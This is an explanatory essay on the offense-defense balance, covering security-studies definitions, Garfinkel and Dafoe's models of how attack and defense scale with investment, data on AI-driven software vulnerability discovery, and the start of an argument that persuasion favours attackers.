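# The offense-defense balance in persuasion, and how it changes as both sides invest more

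## What the offense-defense balance is and how it is measured

The offense-defense balance is how easy attack is compared with defense. The concept comes from security studies, the branch of political science that deals with war and its prevention, where scholars first used it to discuss the capture of territory. When fortifications are strong and armies move slowly, a country can hold off a richer enemy, but it needs far more resources to stay safe when armies move fast. Later writers applied the concept to cyberattacks and biological weapons. With some adjustment, it also fits persuasion, in which people try to change what others believe or choose, and those others try not to be misled.

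AI makes that contest harder to predict because the same kind of system can both write and check persuasive messages in bulk, so more investment in both might help either the persuaders or their targets. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines the general question of who gains when attacker and defender both invest more, using armies and software as cases. There are three main answers for persuasion: attackers may gain from scale, defense may eventually catch up, or the efforts of rival persuaders may largely cancel out. Choosing among them requires a fairly exact definition of the balance, and security scholars have argued for decades over how to define it.

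### Why a tilt toward offense makes states less secure

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the concept its modern form in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. When a state arms only to protect itself, it also becomes better able to attack, so its neighbors feel less safe and arm in turn. Everyone can end up worse off even though nobody wanted a fight. Jervis pointed out that the dilemma is much worse at some times than at others, and tied the difference to how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack.

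Suppose a state can offset each dollar of a rival's arms by spending 60 cents. If the rival adds $100 million of arms, the state restores its safety with $60 million, and any reaction from the rival is smaller again, so the race dies down. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, each response has to be larger than the step that provoked it.

Jervis also asked whether striking first is an advantage, given the forces that already exist. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later proposed treating this first-strike advantage as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. In this usage, the balance concerns only what each side's investment achieves.

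In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) describes ten ways that easy conquest leads to war, including opportunistic expansion, secrecy, failed negotiations and surprise attack. For example, a surprise attack might turn a state with half its rival's forces into one with twice its rival's forces. The attack achieves little if conquest requires a three-to-one advantage, but it decides the war if conquest requires only 1.5 to one, and in that case both governments know this beforehand.

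Beliefs about the balance can do the same damage as the balance itself. Before 1914, most European leaders expected whoever attacked to win quickly, and they planned accordingly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored defenders. The political scientist James Fearon has objected that easy conquest ought to make leaders cautious, since they could lose everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers in the historical record who reasoned that way.

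The offense-defense balance also applies to persuasion, although its consequences for war do not, so how it is defined matters a good deal.

### From a ratio to a function

In a 1995 article, Sean Lynn-Jones, an editor of the journal *International Security*, defined the balance as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that an attacker needs for victory. If a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 definition looks almost identical. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

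Lynn-Jones fixed the outcome and asked how much spending it would take. Van Evera suggested fixing the spending instead, by asking how likely an aggressor is to conquer a target with comparable resources.

Garfinkel and Dafoe derive both from a single object, which they borrow from economists who study competition and conflict. A contest success function is a formula that turns the attacker's and the defender's investments into the attacker's expected success. Write A for what the attacker invests, D for what the defender invests and S for the degree of success. Then

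E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the success the attacker can expect on average. Success may be a plain yes or no, in which case F gives a probability. It may also come in degrees, such as the area of the territory captured or its economic value. The function F holds the full relation between investments and results, and an offense-defense balance is a partial summary of it. Two such summaries are useful.

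**Success-from-a-ratio** is how well the attacker does when the two sides' investments stand in a fixed ratio. If the defender invests r times as much as the attacker, it equals

F(D/r, D)

With r = 1 this is F(D, D), the attacker's prospects at equal spending, which is Van Evera's measure in general form.

**Ratio-for-success** is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches a chosen level of success, s:

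D ÷ min{A : F(A, D) = s}

Garfinkel and Dafoe inverted the fraction used in older definitions so that a higher value would mean that attack is easier. Lynn-Jones's 3:1, for example, becomes one third.

Neither measure defines the units of A and D. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three kinds: resources, such as dollars; capabilities, such as the number of armored divisions; and the utility each side loses by investing, meaning how much worse off the effort leaves it. Dollars are easy to count, but an analyst needs further assumptions to draw strategic conclusions from them. Lost utility often matters most to a strategist but is hard to observe.

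### What a fixed ratio hides

Lynn-Jones defines the balance as a single number, which implies that only the ratio of the two sides' spending matters. If $3 million is just enough to overcome $1 million, then $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million, and $3 billion to overcome $1 billion. In terms of the function, F(kA, kD) = F(A, D) for every positive k, so multiplying both budgets by the same factor changes nothing. This is a strong claim about how conflict works, and it is built into the definition without any argument for it. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid it because they divide by the forces a defender has actually deployed, which allows the ratio to differ from one level of deployment to another. Garfinkel and Dafoe remark that Glaser and Kaufmann did not draw attention to this.

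The ratio-for-success can change as the defender spends more. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a defender building a wall along a border against an attacker who can concentrate on any gap. In an illustration with invented figures, the border is 100 kilometers long and the wall costs $1 million per kilometer. A defender who spends $50 million covers half the border, and the attacker marches through the open half with a force that costs $10 million. The ratio-for-success is 50 ÷ 10, or 5. If the defender spends $100 million, the wall is complete, and the attacker needs a force that costs, say, $200 million to break through it. The ratio-for-success is then 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5.

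When the defender's spending doubled, the price of a successful attack rose twentyfold. With equal budgets, the attacker succeeds at $50 million each but fails at $100 million each. Weapons and skill stayed the same, so the higher investment alone moved the balance toward defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this defensive scaling. Offensive scaling is when higher investment moves the balance toward the attacker. In their models of invasions and software attacks, scaling is offensive at first and then defensive as investment grows, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

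Garfinkel and Dafoe draw a historical parallel with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border. Cost was a significant reason the line did not extend along the Belgian frontier, and the German army took advantage of the gap in 1940. They think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. This is a hypothetical about one campaign, and a richer France might have spent the money on something else, but the argument about the wall does not depend on this example.

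Both of the older definitions also treat victory as all or nothing, and as certain once the attacker has spent enough. These assumptions may work for the capture of a capital, but they fit persuasion poorly because a campaign typically persuades some of its audience, to varying degrees, and has no effect on the rest.

### Whether there is a balance to measure

Many scholars doubt that the concept refers to anything definite. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001), who is sympathetic to the theory, reviewed their objections. A common objection is that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. This objection fails because the balance compares what investments in offense and defense achieve, which doesn't require sorting weapons.

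A more damaging criticism is that the concept includes too much. Van Evera's version covers military technology, doctrine, troop placement, geography, the popularity of governments, alliances and the behavior of neutral states. Richard Betts called this a "bloated concept" and a "gross megavariable" that conflates relative power with the balance. Other critics argued that if the balance includes everything that makes conquest easy, the theory's main prediction, that war follows when conquest is easy, is close to a tautology.

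The scoring is also open to doubt because it relies on Van Evera's "author's estimates", which another scholar might not reproduce. In an example from Lynn-Jones, Germany overrated how much diplomacy favored an aggressor before the Second World War, while other powers overrated the military strength of defense. Although nearly all the beliefs of the period were mistaken, Van Evera let the two errors offset each other and coded the beliefs as close to reality.

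Critics also objected to Glaser and Kaufmann's narrower definition, saying that it ignored how the two sides' actions interact in war and mixed the balance with power and skill. *Correspondence* (1998), by Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, consists of letters from three critics and replies from the theorists. Several scholars then tested versions of the theory against the record of battles and wars and reported that it failed. At a Harvard conference in 2000, Dan Reiter argued that it was time to abandon the theory. Van Evera responded by challenging the critics to find errors in the historical coding.

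Lynn-Jones concedes that the offense-defense balance probably can't be measured directly, even if it depends on technology alone. The same is true of inflation and a car's fuel efficiency, though both are clear ideas. Governments publish somewhat arbitrary figures for both, which are useful because they can be compared from year to year. Lynn-Jones imagines producing a similar figure for the balance through exercises at a US Army training center. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on troops and weapons, and the exercise would be repeated with more and more money for the attacking commander until the attacker won every time, or 70 or 90 percent of the time. The sum the attacker needed would be the balance for that year.

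This is effectively ratio-for-success, and it already allows for chance. In a footnote, Lynn-Jones suggests running the exercise with both brigades and divisions to see whether the answer varies with the size of the forces, and reporting either several balances or an average if it does. Averaging would hide how the balance changes with force size, which is the effect Garfinkel and Dafoe looked for eighteen years later.

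Critics are right that no single balance exists. Lynn-Jones urged scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance and to accept that there are several, for whole systems of states, for regions and for particular pairs of states. For Garfinkel and Dafoe, a balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The blog The Course Correct, which applies the theory to AI and biotechnology, gives an example with invented countries in which the same attacker faces three different balances. To seize half of a mountainous neighbor, the attacker must spend three times as much as the neighbor spends to prevent it (3:1). To seize all of it, the attacker need only match the neighbor's spending, because the neighbor's small population has to spread itself over the whole territory (1:1). Invading a more exposed country next door costs half as much as defending it (1:2).

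Defining the balance for a particular goal and particular actors limits how far evidence about it generalizes. For example, an experiment on how chatbots shift opinions about a tax is weak evidence of how well they defraud pensioners. This definition also does not make the balance easier to measure. Measurement is easier for persuasion than for war, however. Researchers cannot rerun the fighting of 1940 with larger armies, but they can randomly assign people to receive a persuasive message with or without some protection, and can vary the amount of each. They can therefore observe parts of F, at least at the modest levels of investment possible in an experiment.

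### Stating a balance for persuasion

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or choices through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. A doctor who shows a patient the results of a drug trial is persuading her without manipulating her. A salesman who invents the trial, or who keeps her on the phone until she is too tired to think, is manipulating her. Many cases fall in between, such as a true story that a campaigner picks because it is frightening.

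Distinguishing manipulation from persuasion in general matters because persuasion includes good arguments, which have no equivalent in invasion. A country that repels every army has defended itself perfectly, but a person who rejects every argument can no longer learn from anyone else. In a contest over manipulation, the attacker's success should therefore include only changes of mind produced by deception or pressure, and sound advice rejected out of suspicion should count against the defense. Researchers often record only how far opinions moved, regardless of the cause, so their figures describe persuasion in general, and applying them to manipulation requires further argument.

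Anyone who claims that AI favors one side also has to say who the sides are. The attacker might be a lone fraudster, a political party or a government. The defender is seldom a single body with a single budget. It may include the person who receives the message, the platform that carries it, a bank that holds up a suspicious payment, or a defensive AI, meaning an AI system that checks, filters or answers attempts to influence the person or institution it acts for. Whoever pays for the defense may not be the one who suffers when it fails. When two campaigns compete for the same voters, both are attacking, and each is the other's main obstacle. Economists have derived separate contest functions for this situation.

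Measuring the balance requires a threshold for what counts as success. A fraudster who writes to a million people and is content with a hundred victims faces a very different task from a party that needs to persuade half of them, even if the messages and the filters are the same.

Finally, a measure of the balance must specify the unit of investment, because the choice can change the answer. If computing becomes cheaper, the same budget buys more messages and more checks, so investment grows when measured in capabilities but not when measured in dollars. For an ordinary person, defense may mainly take time and attention, which budgets don't include. A well-specified question would be whether the share of a bank's customers who are tricked into sending money in a given year goes up or down if fraudsters and the bank both double their spending in dollars.

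## Why rising investment can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe derive OD-scaling from two models simple enough to calculate by hand, one of the search for flaws in software and one of the invasion of a country.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe explain that growth in quantity is easier to forecast than most technological change. They borrow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between new forms of force and the expansion of existing ones. The first dreadnought battleships were a new form of force, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was an expansion. Militaries learn to use a new weapon partly by trial and error, which limits how well anyone can foresee its effects, but the effects of adding more of a familiar weapon may follow regular patterns. AI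 can bring both kinds of change, but another copy of a program costs little to run, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect changes in quantity to become harder to ignore.

### Undiscovered software flaws

A zero day is a flaw in software that its developers and users do not know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero days in Windows.

In the model, an attacker and a defender search the same software. The defender stands for everyone with an interest in repairing flaws, such as the developer and outside researchers. The attacker succeeds by finding flaws that the defender has missed, and S is the number of such flaws. Let N be the total number of flaws, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker then finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning N or A, whichever is smaller, because nobody can find more flaws than exist.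 The defender misses N − min(N, D). If the two sides search independently, the defender has missed the same share of the attacker's finds as of all flaws, so

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose the software has 10 flaws and each unit of effort finds one. If each side puts in one unit, the attacker finds one flaw and the defender has a 90 percent chance of having missed it, so the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws. At five units each, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has missed half of them on average, which leaves 2.5, the highest number the attacker can expect when both sides invest equally. At 10 units each, both sides have found every flaw and the attacker has none left to use.

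Ratio-for-success, the defender's investment divided by the smallest attack that reaches a chosen result, follows the same curve. An attacker who wants to expect to find one usable flaw needs about 1.1 units of effort if the defender invests one unit, two if the defender invests five, and 10 if the defender invests nine. If the defender invests more than nine, no amount of effort is enough, because less than one flaw is left to find.

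An attacker with more resources has more usable flaws at first but still ends up with none. With four times the defender's effort, the attacker would hold 7.5 usable flaws when the defender's effort is 2.5 and none once the defender's effort reaches 10.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defensive searches barely hinder attackers, because attackers are unlikely to hold the same flaws that defenders find. The model gives the same result as long as both sides find only a small part of the flaws that exist. RAND researchers later estimated that others rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held zero days each year, a figure that Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite in *SoK*, a survey of AI in software security. If that figure roughly matches the share of the surface that defenders cover in a year, they were far below the halfway point. According to the formula, doubling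 both sides' effort from that level would raise the attacker's stock of usable flaws by almost 90 percent.

### Breaking through a front line

An earlier version of this argument was made about land warfare. In 1960 the military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a minimum number of troops for each stretch of front. With fewer, the defender leaves weak points where the attacker can mass forces. John Mearsheimer and other analysts later used the idea to estimate how many troops NATO needed to stop a Soviet invasion.

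Garfinkel and Dafoe model the problem as a front with N points, all of which the defender tries to hold. S is the size of the attacking force that gets through. Advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover, so the attacker must use up B units of force to destroy one unit of defense. B is three by a traditional rule of thumb. At most M units of force can fight usefully at one point, because crowded troops obstruct one another and are an easy target for artillery.

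The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, so the defender's best plan is to spread out evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker's best plan is to send M to as many points as the army can fill. Neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The force that gets through is then

E[S] = the sum, over all N points, of max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N))

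where aᵢ is the force the attacker sends to point i. It equals M at each point until the army runs short, whatever is left over at the next point, and zero elsewhere.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, there are 10 points, B is 2 and M is 1. If both armies have a size of 2, the defender has 0.2 units at each point, and the attacker sends one unit, the most M allows, to each of two points. Because B is 2, the attacker loses 0.4 units destroying the defense at each of these points, so 0.6 gets through at each, or 1.2 in total. As both armies grow from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5, the total that gets through rises and then falls: 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.

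A defender of size 5 has only half a unit at each point, well short of the maximum, but that is enough to stop every attack. The attacker must use a full unit to defeat half a unit, and no more than a full unit fits at each point, so even an attacker with 50 units would get nothing through. The force an attacker needs rises steeply as the defender's size approaches 5. To get one unit through, the attacker needs 1.8 units against a defender of size 2, 5 units against a defender of size 4, and 10 units against a defender of size 4.5.

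The model treats every point as identical and leaves out reinforcements. In 1991 Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a much more detailed one, with several dozen parameters, and it gives the same rise and fall.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the mechanism with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies deceived the German army about where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their forces over many plausible sites. The Allies had far more troops at the chosen beaches but still took several times as many casualties as the defenders, and they had trouble fitting everyone onto Sword Beach. The Germans could have comfortably held every plausible site if both sides had had much larger forces, while the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve anything inland if both forces had been much smaller. Like the Maginot Line example, this one relies on judgments about wars that never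 happened, so it illustrates the model more than it confirms it.

### The four conditions

The two models share a structure. The attack surface is the full set of points at which an attack could succeed, and each point is an attack vector. Coverage is how much of a side's effort goes to a given vector, up to some maximum. On a front, the vectors are places and coverage is the force stationed there. In software, the vectors are flaws, and coverage is all or nothing, since a side either has found a flaw or has not. Each vector has a small contest of its own, and the results combine into the success of the whole attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that OD-scaling occurs when four conditions hold together:

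- Local defense superiority: an attack on a fully covered point achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender fully covers every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to achieve something at one point or more, because the attacker covers it much better than the defender does.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it achieves almost nothing at every point, and it achieves something if it achieves something at even one.

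When neither side invests, the attacker gets nothing. As investment grows, the attacker's success must rise at first, because gap exploitation lets the attacker succeed somewhere and aggregative success makes that count for the attack as a whole. At high investment, it must fall again, because saturation means that the defender fully covers every point, local defense superiority means that each attack fails, and aggregative success means that the attack as a whole fails too.

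These conditions are sufficient but, as Garfinkel and Dafoe note, not necessary. They determine how the curve begins and ends, but not how high it rises or how much investment it takes before it turns down, and the curve may rise and fall more than once. A society could meet all four conditions and still spend a century on the part of the curve that favors attackers. The result also assumes that defenders invest, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats as an open question for companies outside the technical elite.

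Aggregative success is harder to achieve than it seems when the attack surface is very large. If an attacker tries once at each of a million fully covered points, and one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, a hundred attacks get through. Whether a hundred successful attacks count as almost nothing depends on what the attacker wants.

### Missiles and drone swarms

For an attack with missiles on a warship, Garfinkel and Dafoe reach a different result. They take a formula from the military analysts Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, in which the ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles and divides them evenly. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

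E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile, and each missile that gets through has a 50 percent chance of hitting the ship. If the attacker fires 10 missiles and the ship fires 10 interceptors, on average two missiles get through and one hits. If each side fires 100, the average rises to 10 hits. The share of missiles that get through depends only on the ratio of interceptors to missiles, so when both sides grow equally, the share stays the same but more missiles hit. Equal growth therefore helps only the attacker. The defender can still gain by growing faster than the attacker. Firing 20 interceptors at 10 missiles, for example, cuts the average from 1 hit to 0.2.

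Once a defender finds and repairs a software flaw, no attacker can use it. Missile defense differs because each interceptor can be used only once, so every new missile requires another interceptor.

The formula would stop applying at defensive saturation, when the ship could fill the air with so many interceptors that every path to it was blocked. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because interceptors packed that tightly would interfere with one another and endanger friendly forces, and a ship can store and launch only so many. They conclude that missile defense probably shows offensive scaling at every level of investment.

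Drone swarms look similar at first. In one scenario that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, an attacker sends millions of cheap exploding drones at a group of warships, which the defender protects mainly with its own swarm. However, defensive drones can hover in place, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so the defender might be able to saturate the space around a ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe call eventual OD-scaling plausible but far from certain. If guns turn out to be the better defense against drones, the size of the defending swarm matters less.

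### What the models leave out

Both main models consist of a single round, in which each side applies everything it has at once. With several rounds, each side can watch what the other has done and adapt. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding rounds would usually leave the pattern intact, but they had not explored this hypothesis in depth.

The software model also assumes that each unit of effort turns up a new flaw until none is left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns do not overturn the mechanism. But diminishing returns can greatly delay the benefit to the defender. Suppose each unit of effort instead turns up a random flaw, which that side may already have found. With 10 flaws and 10 units of effort each, the attacker expects about 2.3 usable flaws, compared with none under the original formula. The expected number falls to about 1.1 at 20 units each and 0.4 at 30,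 and it keeps falling with more effort but never reaches zero.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that no new flaws appear. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl, points out that every repair and every new feature risks adding another flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise predict that defenders will win in the long run provided that they find most flaws and do so faster than new ones appear. Software defenders therefore have to keep finding flaws to stay at saturation.

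The model also counts a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice someone has to write a repair, test it and install it. Several papers from 2026 separate finding from fixing:

- In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), new flaws keep arriving and each organization can repair only so many at a time. Overloaded staff also get worse at deciding which flaws are urgent. Faster discovery alone is then not enough to protect the organization.
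- In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attackers already exploiting a flaw draw in others for as long as it stays open. A few flaws with very long delays can attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits per flaw grows without limit. A defender with a good typical repair time could still do badly because of the slowest cases.
- In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender chooses how fast to find and repair flaws, knowing that the attacker will respond. Enough investment can always deter the attack, but the defender may find it cheaper to stop short and accept some losses.

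OD-scaling can still hold, but "investment" has to include repair. A defender who spends only on detection may never reach the part of the curve that favors defense.

The last major assumption is that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. Suppose again that the software has 10 flaws and each side finds five. If they search independently, the attacker has 2.5 usable flaws on average. If both use the same tool and find the same five, the attacker has none. If the attacker finds the five that the defender missed, all five are usable. Correlation therefore favors the defender, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might increase it, since highly optimized tools could find the same flaws. That could offset attackers' early advantage from growth, so they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

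There are signs that separate searchers are converging on the same flaws. Stenberg reports that the curl project now gets very detailed duplicate reports of the same flaw, which suggests that the reporters used AI. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. In the model, a shared discovery is a win for the defender, but the PHP case shows that the defender must also repair the flaw before the other finders use it. An attacker who knows which tools the defender runs can also search where those tools are weak, which makes their discoveries less correlated.

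### When attackers wear down the defense

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, a fully covered point stays covered however much the attacker spends. Bono (2026) drops that assumption in *The Adversarial Discount*. Attackers respond to good detection by investing in evasion, and to good sorting of alarms by setting off more than the defender can sort. Each unit of defense is therefore worth less as the attacker invests more, and this loss is the "adversarial discount."

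Bono writes the chance that an attacker breaks in, q, as

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a) × d × s)]

Here a and d are the attacker's and the defender's investment in AI, q₀ is the chance of a break-in before either side invests, and s measures how much useful information the defender has about attacks. The function h(a) grows with the attacker's investment because AI makes attacks more powerful. The effectiveness of a unit of defense, δ(a), shrinks as the attacker invests.

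Bono then compares the effect of one more unit of attack with that of one more unit of defense. The ratio between them, R, is below 1 when the extra unit of defense does more and above 1 when the extra unit of attack does more:

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a) × d × s) / (h(a) × δ(a) × s) + |δ′(a)| × d / δ(a)

The marks in h′ and δ′ denote rates of change. The first term comes from stronger attacks, and the second from the erosion of defenses already in place. Both grow with d. To illustrate with invented values, suppose that δ and s equal 1, the attacker is only starting to invest, and its first steps raise h at a rate of 0.5 and lower δ at a rate of 1. Then R = 0.5(1 + d) + d. A defender who has invested nothing has R = 0.5 and a clear advantage at the margin, but loses that advantage by investing more. The two sides are level at d = 1/3, and at d = 1 an extra unit of attack does twice as much as an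 extra unit of defense.

This result is limited. R applies only to the next unit of investment, and more defense still lowers the chance of a break-in at any given level of attack. Part of the rise in R also comes from ordinary diminishing returns, since the first term would grow with d even if attackers could not erode anything.

We can also use the formula to address Garfinkel and Dafoe's question about equal growth. Suppose q₀ = 50 percent, s = 1, h(a) = √(1 + a) and δ(a) = 1/(1 + a), which all fit Bono's assumptions. If both sides raise their investment from 0 to 1, the chance of a break-in falls from 50 to 49 percent. It rises to 53 percent when both invest 3, and to 61 percent when both invest 8. Growth therefore helps the defender slightly at first and then helps the attacker, which is the reverse of OD-scaling. If attackers could not erode defenses, δ would stay at 1 and the chance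 of a break-in when both invest 8 would be only 25 percent. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show how much the result depends on erosion.

A correct repair removes a flaw permanently, however attackers adapt. But attackers can study a filter that recognizes suspicious behavior and learn to evade it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition of local defense superiority is therefore reasonable for repairs but doubtful for filters. Bono thinks defenders would reduce the discount by attacking their own systems and fixing what they find, but would not eliminate it, because attackers can adapt at once while defenders have to change working systems safely.

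The arms race in Bono's model can end. Under fairly mild conditions on how fast defenses erode, the model has at most one outcome in which both sides keep investing. If defenses erode slowly, the attacker gives up on AI once the defender has invested a moderate amount. If they erode quickly, both sides end up spending heavily and R stays high.

Bono's main counterweight is information. Suppose a defender has to protect N separate systems, such as email, laptops and cloud storage, with a fixed capacity to analyze warning signs. Before either side has invested, the ratio is

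R₀ = α × N / (δ₀ × s × [1 + γ(N − 1)])

where α is how much the first unit of AI strengthens an attack, δ₀ is the initial effectiveness of defense, and γ is how much a warning sign on one system helps to detect attacks on the others, from 0 to 1. If R₀ is 0.5 for a single system, it is 5 for ten systems that share nothing. With γ at one half it is about 0.9, and with complete sharing it is 0.5 again, however many systems there are. This is a different correlation from the one in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which concerns whether attacker and defender find the same flaws. Both favor the defender.

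### Whether software security has turned toward defense

Software is the only one of these cases where both sides' capabilities have recently grown many times over, so it offers a rough test. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, considered how AI would affect each, and concluded that no single answer covers the whole domain. A narrower question is whether defenders are running out of flaws to find. Security expert Bruce Schneier has suggested that tools will eventually find and repair every flaw in a given program.

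Discovery has sped up. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 newly published flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number that developers published for their own software rose 2.8 times, while the number from third parties rose 1.6 times, which suggests that developers have gained the most so far. But defenders find more flaws as they invest more, both before and after the peak, so we can't tell from the count alone where they are on the curve. Nobody knows N, either. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Alex Gaynor, who works at Anthropic, describes the number of flaws in a body of code as one of the hardest things for a security engineer to determine.

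Stenberg proposes a test that avoids the problem. If tools are close to finding everything, the old flaws should run out and new reports should concern only recently written code, so the average age of reported flaws would fall. In April 2026 it had not begun to fall for curl, and Stenberg concluded, "We are not close." A month later, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding flaws, had found just one in curl. The release of October 14 then fixed twenty-two, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), so the single finding in May was probably not a sign that the flaws were running out.

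Stenberg says a single project is weak evidence, but broader data show the same pattern. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the code, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old between 6 and 11 times as often in late 2026 as in 2025. Old flaws also made up a larger share of the total. Studies from before AI had reached different conclusions about whether flaws run out. One found no clear decline in flaws in mature software, while another found that flaws declined in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits.

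Repair has not sped up to match. At the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports to software makers, the median time to a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws that researchers sent them in bulk. Attacks have not become faster either. Among flaws that attackers soon exploited, the median time from publication to the listing of an attack has been 2 to 5 days every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that defenders have absorbed the extra findings or that attackers are not yet using the new tools widely, but say they cannot tell from the records which is right. Software has not yet shown a visible shift toward defense or the surge in successful attacks that the rising part of the curve might suggest.

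### Social engineering

Many attackers get into a computer system by deceiving a person, for example with an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not analyze such social engineering, but listed it with blockades, pathogens and terrorism as a case worth considering in future work. To extend their model to deception, someone would have to identify the attack vectors, define what it means to cover one fully, and determine whether it stays covered once attackers adapt. A developer can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to every user, but a warning about a trick has to work separately on each person.

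## The case that persuasion favors the attacker as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models come to favor the defender as both sides invest more, because the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and a covered point stays safe. Both assumptions may fail for persuasion. A persuader can always make up another claim, nobody can repair a mind the way a developer repairs a program, and a false claim often takes less effort to make than to refute.

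These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. A defender may be at a steep disadvantage at every level of spending without the disadvantage growing as both sides spend more. Showing that persuasion increasingly favors the attacker requires explaining why equal increases in spending would help the attacker more than the defender.

### A supply of claims that never runs out

There is no obvious limit to the number of false claims an attacker can make, whereas software has a finite number of flaws and a border has a finite length. When a fact-checker refutes a story about rigged voting machines, a campaigner can switch to one about dead people voting, which the first refutation does nothing to stop. The attacker adds new claims while the defender is still answering the old ones, so the defender never covers them all.

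The contest then resembles the missile attack on a warship, in which each interceptor works only once. The same formula applies if A is the number of false claims and D the number of rebuttals:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here S is the number of false claims that a person ends up believing, Q is the chance that the person believes a claim nobody has answered, and P is the chance that a rebuttal works. Suppose, for illustration, that Q is 0.1 and P is 0.6. With ten claims and one rebuttal to each, the person ends up with 10 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.4 false beliefs on average. With a thousand claims and one rebuttal to each, the average is 40, a hundred times as many, even though the defender stops the same share of claims. To keep the average at 0.4, the defender would need about six rebuttals per claim, or 6,000 in total.

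These figures assume the person sees every rebuttal. *Rescuing Counterspeech*, a 2024 paper on answering misinformation, points out that replies must match the scale and speed of false claims, and that a reply is useless if the person who believed the claim never sees it. If the person sees only half the rebuttals, P is effectively 0.3, and a thousand claims leave 70 false beliefs.

The illustration also assumes that every claim is new. If the thousand messages only repeat 50 stories, and the defender can show the same rebuttal next to every copy, 50 rebuttals are enough. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the content of a false story matters less than the broad narrative it supports. There are far fewer narratives than stories, so a defender might do better by answering the narrative. But people who already favor a narrative may accept any story that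 fits it, in which case refuting one story achieves little.

### Why minds are hard to patch

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full model for fear of misuse. Critics borrowed computer security's argument that publishing a weakness helps defenders fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when this argument holds.

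In their framework, publishing research helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The attackers who gain most therefore have enough skill to apply a discovery but not enough to make it. The same two factors determine how much defenders learn. Whether that knowledge protects anyone also depends on how many people work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

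Software does well on the last two counts because a single repair can protect every user. Locks do worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. At the extreme, the blueprint of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles a flaw in physical locks more than a flaw in software, which is easier to fix, because it exploits ordinary social life. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is useful and deeply ingrained. Warning everyone to distrust what they hear or read also burdens honest communication and may lead people to reject true information.

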